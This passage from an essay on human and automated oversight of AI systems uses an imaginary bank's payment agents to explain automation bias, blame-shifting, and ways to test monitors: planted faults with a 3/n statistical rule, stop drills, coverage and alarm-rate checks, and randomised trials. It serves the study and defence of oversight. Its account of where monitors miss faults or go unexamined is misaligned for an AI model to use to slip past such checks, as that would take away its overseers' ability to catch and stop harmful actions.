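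Experience only partly protects people from following bad AI advice. In a small study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only about 45%.

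The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding a person tended to improve results when the person was more accurate than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was more accurate. These experiments mostly measured average accuracy, so a person could still be worth having to catch a rare, disastrous error, but an operator should test whether the person can do that.

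The design of the task can help. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice if they first had to record their own decision. The bank could have its reviewers judge an invoice before they see the agent's explanation for paying it.

### Who takes the blame

A person who cannot prevent a failure may still be useful to the organisation as someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A nominal overseer absorbs blame that might otherwise fall on the people who designed or bought the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

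Green's example is the arrest of a Black man in Detroit after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a crime. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the police investigation, and the chief said facial recognition had not failed. The detective and commanding officer faced discipline, but the department's leaders had chosen the software, which the chief estimated was wrong 96% of the time.

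Green accepts that the detective could have investigated more carefully. Blame was similarly mixed in a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

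An overseer's negligence and an employer's bad design can both contribute to an accident, so an investigation should examine each. At the bank, it should establish whether the reviewer had the relevant information, enough time and the power to hold the payment. If the reviewer had 150 alarms to examine that day, the person who set the staffing level should have to explain that workload.

### Designing for distrust

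Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), Laux borrows six principles from democratic government, which also tries to limit the damage unreliable people in power can do. The principles are justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability before a court or similar authority, and transparency.

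Under these principles, the bank's reviewers would write down why they released a held payment and serve for a fixed period before moving to other work. More than one person would make the important decisions, and no overseer could both set a limit and approve exceptions to it. A supplier could appeal a hold, and the bank would publish how often its reviewers were wrong.

Laux presents these as principles, not experimental findings, and some could backfire. When people decide together, each may leave the work to the others, as in the experiment where people with a partner made fewer checks. To guard against this, the bank could have two reviewers decide separately and then compare their answers.

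Green would go further and require evidence before anyone uses the system. A government agency would have to publish its reasons for adopting an algorithm and evidence that the proposed human oversight works, then obtain approval after public review. A bank's board could demand the same before it lets AI agents send money. The following tests would supply much of this evidence.

### Planted faults

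A planted fault is a harmful-looking action that testers introduce to see whether the monitor stops it. For example, they might submit a forged invoice whose payment they can recover. Airports continuously test their screeners this way by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and telling the screener afterwards that the weapon wasn't real.

If a monitor misses a share p of such faults, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score:

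**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show a miss rate below 1%, a bank therefore needs about 300 tests without a miss.

| Planted faults | Misses | Miss rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A good monitor can fail this test by chance. One that misses 0.5% of faults, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 300. The bank could instead run about 630 tests and allow two misses, which would support the same conclusion. A monitor that misses 0.1% of faults would pass the longer test 97% of the time, compared with 74% for the shorter one. The bank has to choose the number of tests beforehand so that it can't keep testing until the result looks good.

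It takes far fewer than 300 tests to expose a bad monitor. The imaginary bank's monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, so 30 tests would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one miss. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

The 3/n rule works only if the planted faults are a representative sample of the faults that matter. Three hundred copies of one forged invoice amount to little more than a single test, especially against a fixed rule that always gives the same answer. A perfect score on forged invoices doesn't show whether the monitor would catch leaked contracts, which need their own tests. Even a varied set leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

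Testing also changes how people behave. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. If the bank planted ten faults a day for a month, its reviewers would see about 18 true alarms a day instead of nine, and might be more alert than usual. Spreading the same 300 tests over a year would add fewer than one true alarm a day.

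The bank should record which stage caught each fault. If the gateway's rules stop all 300 forged invoices, the test has not measured how well the reviewers catch faults. Testers should therefore also place some faults directly in the reviewers' queue.

### Timed stop drills

A drill measures how long the bank takes to stop its agents. Timing should start at the first wrong action, not the first alarm, and end when the last queued payment has stopped. Testers can use an agent that sends small sums to an account they control, and should hold some drills at night or on a public holiday. The bank then compares the slowest result with its 20-minute time budget.

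The 3/n rule also applies to drills, but it is too rough for small numbers, so the exact formula is better. If the bank stops its agents in time in all 12 monthly drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. A drill also puts less pressure on staff than a real incident. A duty manager may stop a test agent without hesitation, but wait for more evidence before stopping real agents on the busiest day of the month.

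### The share of activity covered

A monitor cannot catch a fault in an action that never reaches it. To measure coverage, the bank can divide the number of actions the monitor examined by the total in a record that the monitor's staff do not control, such as the payment network's. Local Law 144 has no equivalent total, because the city keeps no list of the employers that use hiring tools. Wright and colleagues could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

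High coverage can still leave a dangerous gap. If the monitor examines 99% of a million daily actions, 10,000 go unexamined, and they may all come from one server that somebody forgot to connect. Testers should find out what the unexamined actions have in common and how much money they involve. The coverage figure measures only whether the monitor received an action, not whether it judged the action well.

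Operators sometimes do not know how many AI systems they have. The New York State Comptroller criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). An outsider should compare the official list with other evidence, such as software bills and the accounts authorised to make payments.

### Alarms compared with the number expected

Given its catch rate and false-alarm rate, the imaginary bank's monitor should raise about 1,009 alarms a day. If alarms occur at random, the daily number typically varies by about 32, so a fall to 600 is very unlikely to be chance. The agents may have improved, someone may have raised a limit, or part of the monitor may have failed. At FirstEnergy in 2003, operators saw no alarms and took this as a sign that the grid was healthy.

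The number of true interventions is just as ambiguous. A monitor that stops two forged invoices a month may be catching all of them or only two out of 40. Planted faults can help distinguish these cases. If the monitor still catches nearly all the planted faults while raising fewer alarms, the decline in alarms is probably good news.

A second review of real cases can also help, and it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to invent realistic faults. The Comptroller's auditors did this when they repeated the city's 32 reviews. At the bank, outside reviewers could examine 1,000 of the agent's refusals of new clients. If they found 30 wrongful refusals and the monitor had flagged 24 of them, its catch rate would be about 80%. The true rate could be lower because the outside reviewers may also miss some errors, particularly if they rely on the same records or AI model as the monitor.

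### Interventions overruled

An outsider should ask how often managers release actions that the monitor held, who releases them and why. The percentage released means little on its own, because it depends on how many of the monitor's alarms are false. At the imaginary bank, about 1,000 of the 1,009 daily alarms are false, so reviewers should release more than 99% of held payments. If few of a monitor's alarms are false, reviewers should release a much smaller share.

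Finding out what happened afterwards is more useful. Testers could take 300 released payments and check each with the supplier. If none is fraudulent, the fraud rate among all released payments is likely to be below 1%. That would still allow up to ten fraudulent releases a day, so the bank should check the largest payments separately. Releases that cluster before a deadline, or that one manager approves against a reviewer's advice, also deserve a closer look.

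Some regulators treat it as a warning sign when a human reviewer always agrees with an AI system. The UK's data protection regulator suggests in its guidance that an organisation should regard decisions made this way as fully automated. But a reviewer could easily meet a target for disagreement by overruling the system at random, so an operator should count how many disagreements turned out to be right.

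### Findings that lead to changes

The New York City Comptroller issued 134 recommendations to city agencies in the 2024 fiscal year. The agencies agreed to carry out 74% of them and to partly carry out another 10%, and the Comptroller publicly tracks their progress. An operator could keep a similar public list of the faults its testers find.

After an agency agrees to recommendations, it still has to carry them out. The State Comptroller made recommendations on the city's use of AI in 2023 and found in April 2026 that the city had only partly implemented them. The city had written preliminary guidance, set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but some of the assessments were voluntary. A committee can be necessary for reform, but it is also the kind of visible structure that Edelman describes.

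The bank should therefore close a finding only when a tester has reproduced the original failure and the monitor has caught it. An outsider can ask what share of serious findings the bank closed on time, and how old the oldest open one is. Testers could raise the share closed on time by recommending only easy fixes, so the outsider should also read some of the recommendations.

### Comparing results with and without oversight

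Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. None of the tests so far measures that reduction directly. The bank could measure it by randomly choosing which small payments get human review before they are sent, since it can afford to refund small payments. Suppose five million payments without review included 50 wrong ones and five million with review included 25. The difference would be almost three times the usual variation due to chance.

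If the trial showed no difference, the bank could move its reviewers to work where they might do more good. But the bank should not run such a trial on actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm, so the trial would not test the most important part of the monitor's work.

### When symbolic structures gain real force

Some scholars think a weak structure can be a useful start. The sociologist Robin Stryker argues in *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) that giving managers a role in shaping what the law means does not always harm equality at work. A compliance officer appointed for show may take the job seriously. Employees, journalists and courts can also hold a company to its published promises.

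Evidence from Edelman's own field supports this view. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and evaluations did little to increase the share of women and minorities in management, but making particular people responsible for progress did much more. Training and other programmes also worked better in workplaces that had assigned this responsibility. Krieger and colleagues cite this research to distinguish common but ineffective structures from those with concrete goals that someone must answer for.

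The North American grid's reliability standards developed in a similar way. They were voluntary in 2003, but when Congress and regulators made standards enforceable, they could build on existing rules and an existing organisation, which was probably faster than creating both from nothing. However, the change happened only because of the 2003 blackout, and a symbolic monitor can delay reform by persuading people that they are already protected.

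A weak monitor is worth keeping if the bank has a plan with deadlines for connecting it to the gateway, giving someone the power to act on its alarms and having outsiders test it. Until it passes those tests, the board should set the agents' permissions and spending limits as if the monitor did not exist.
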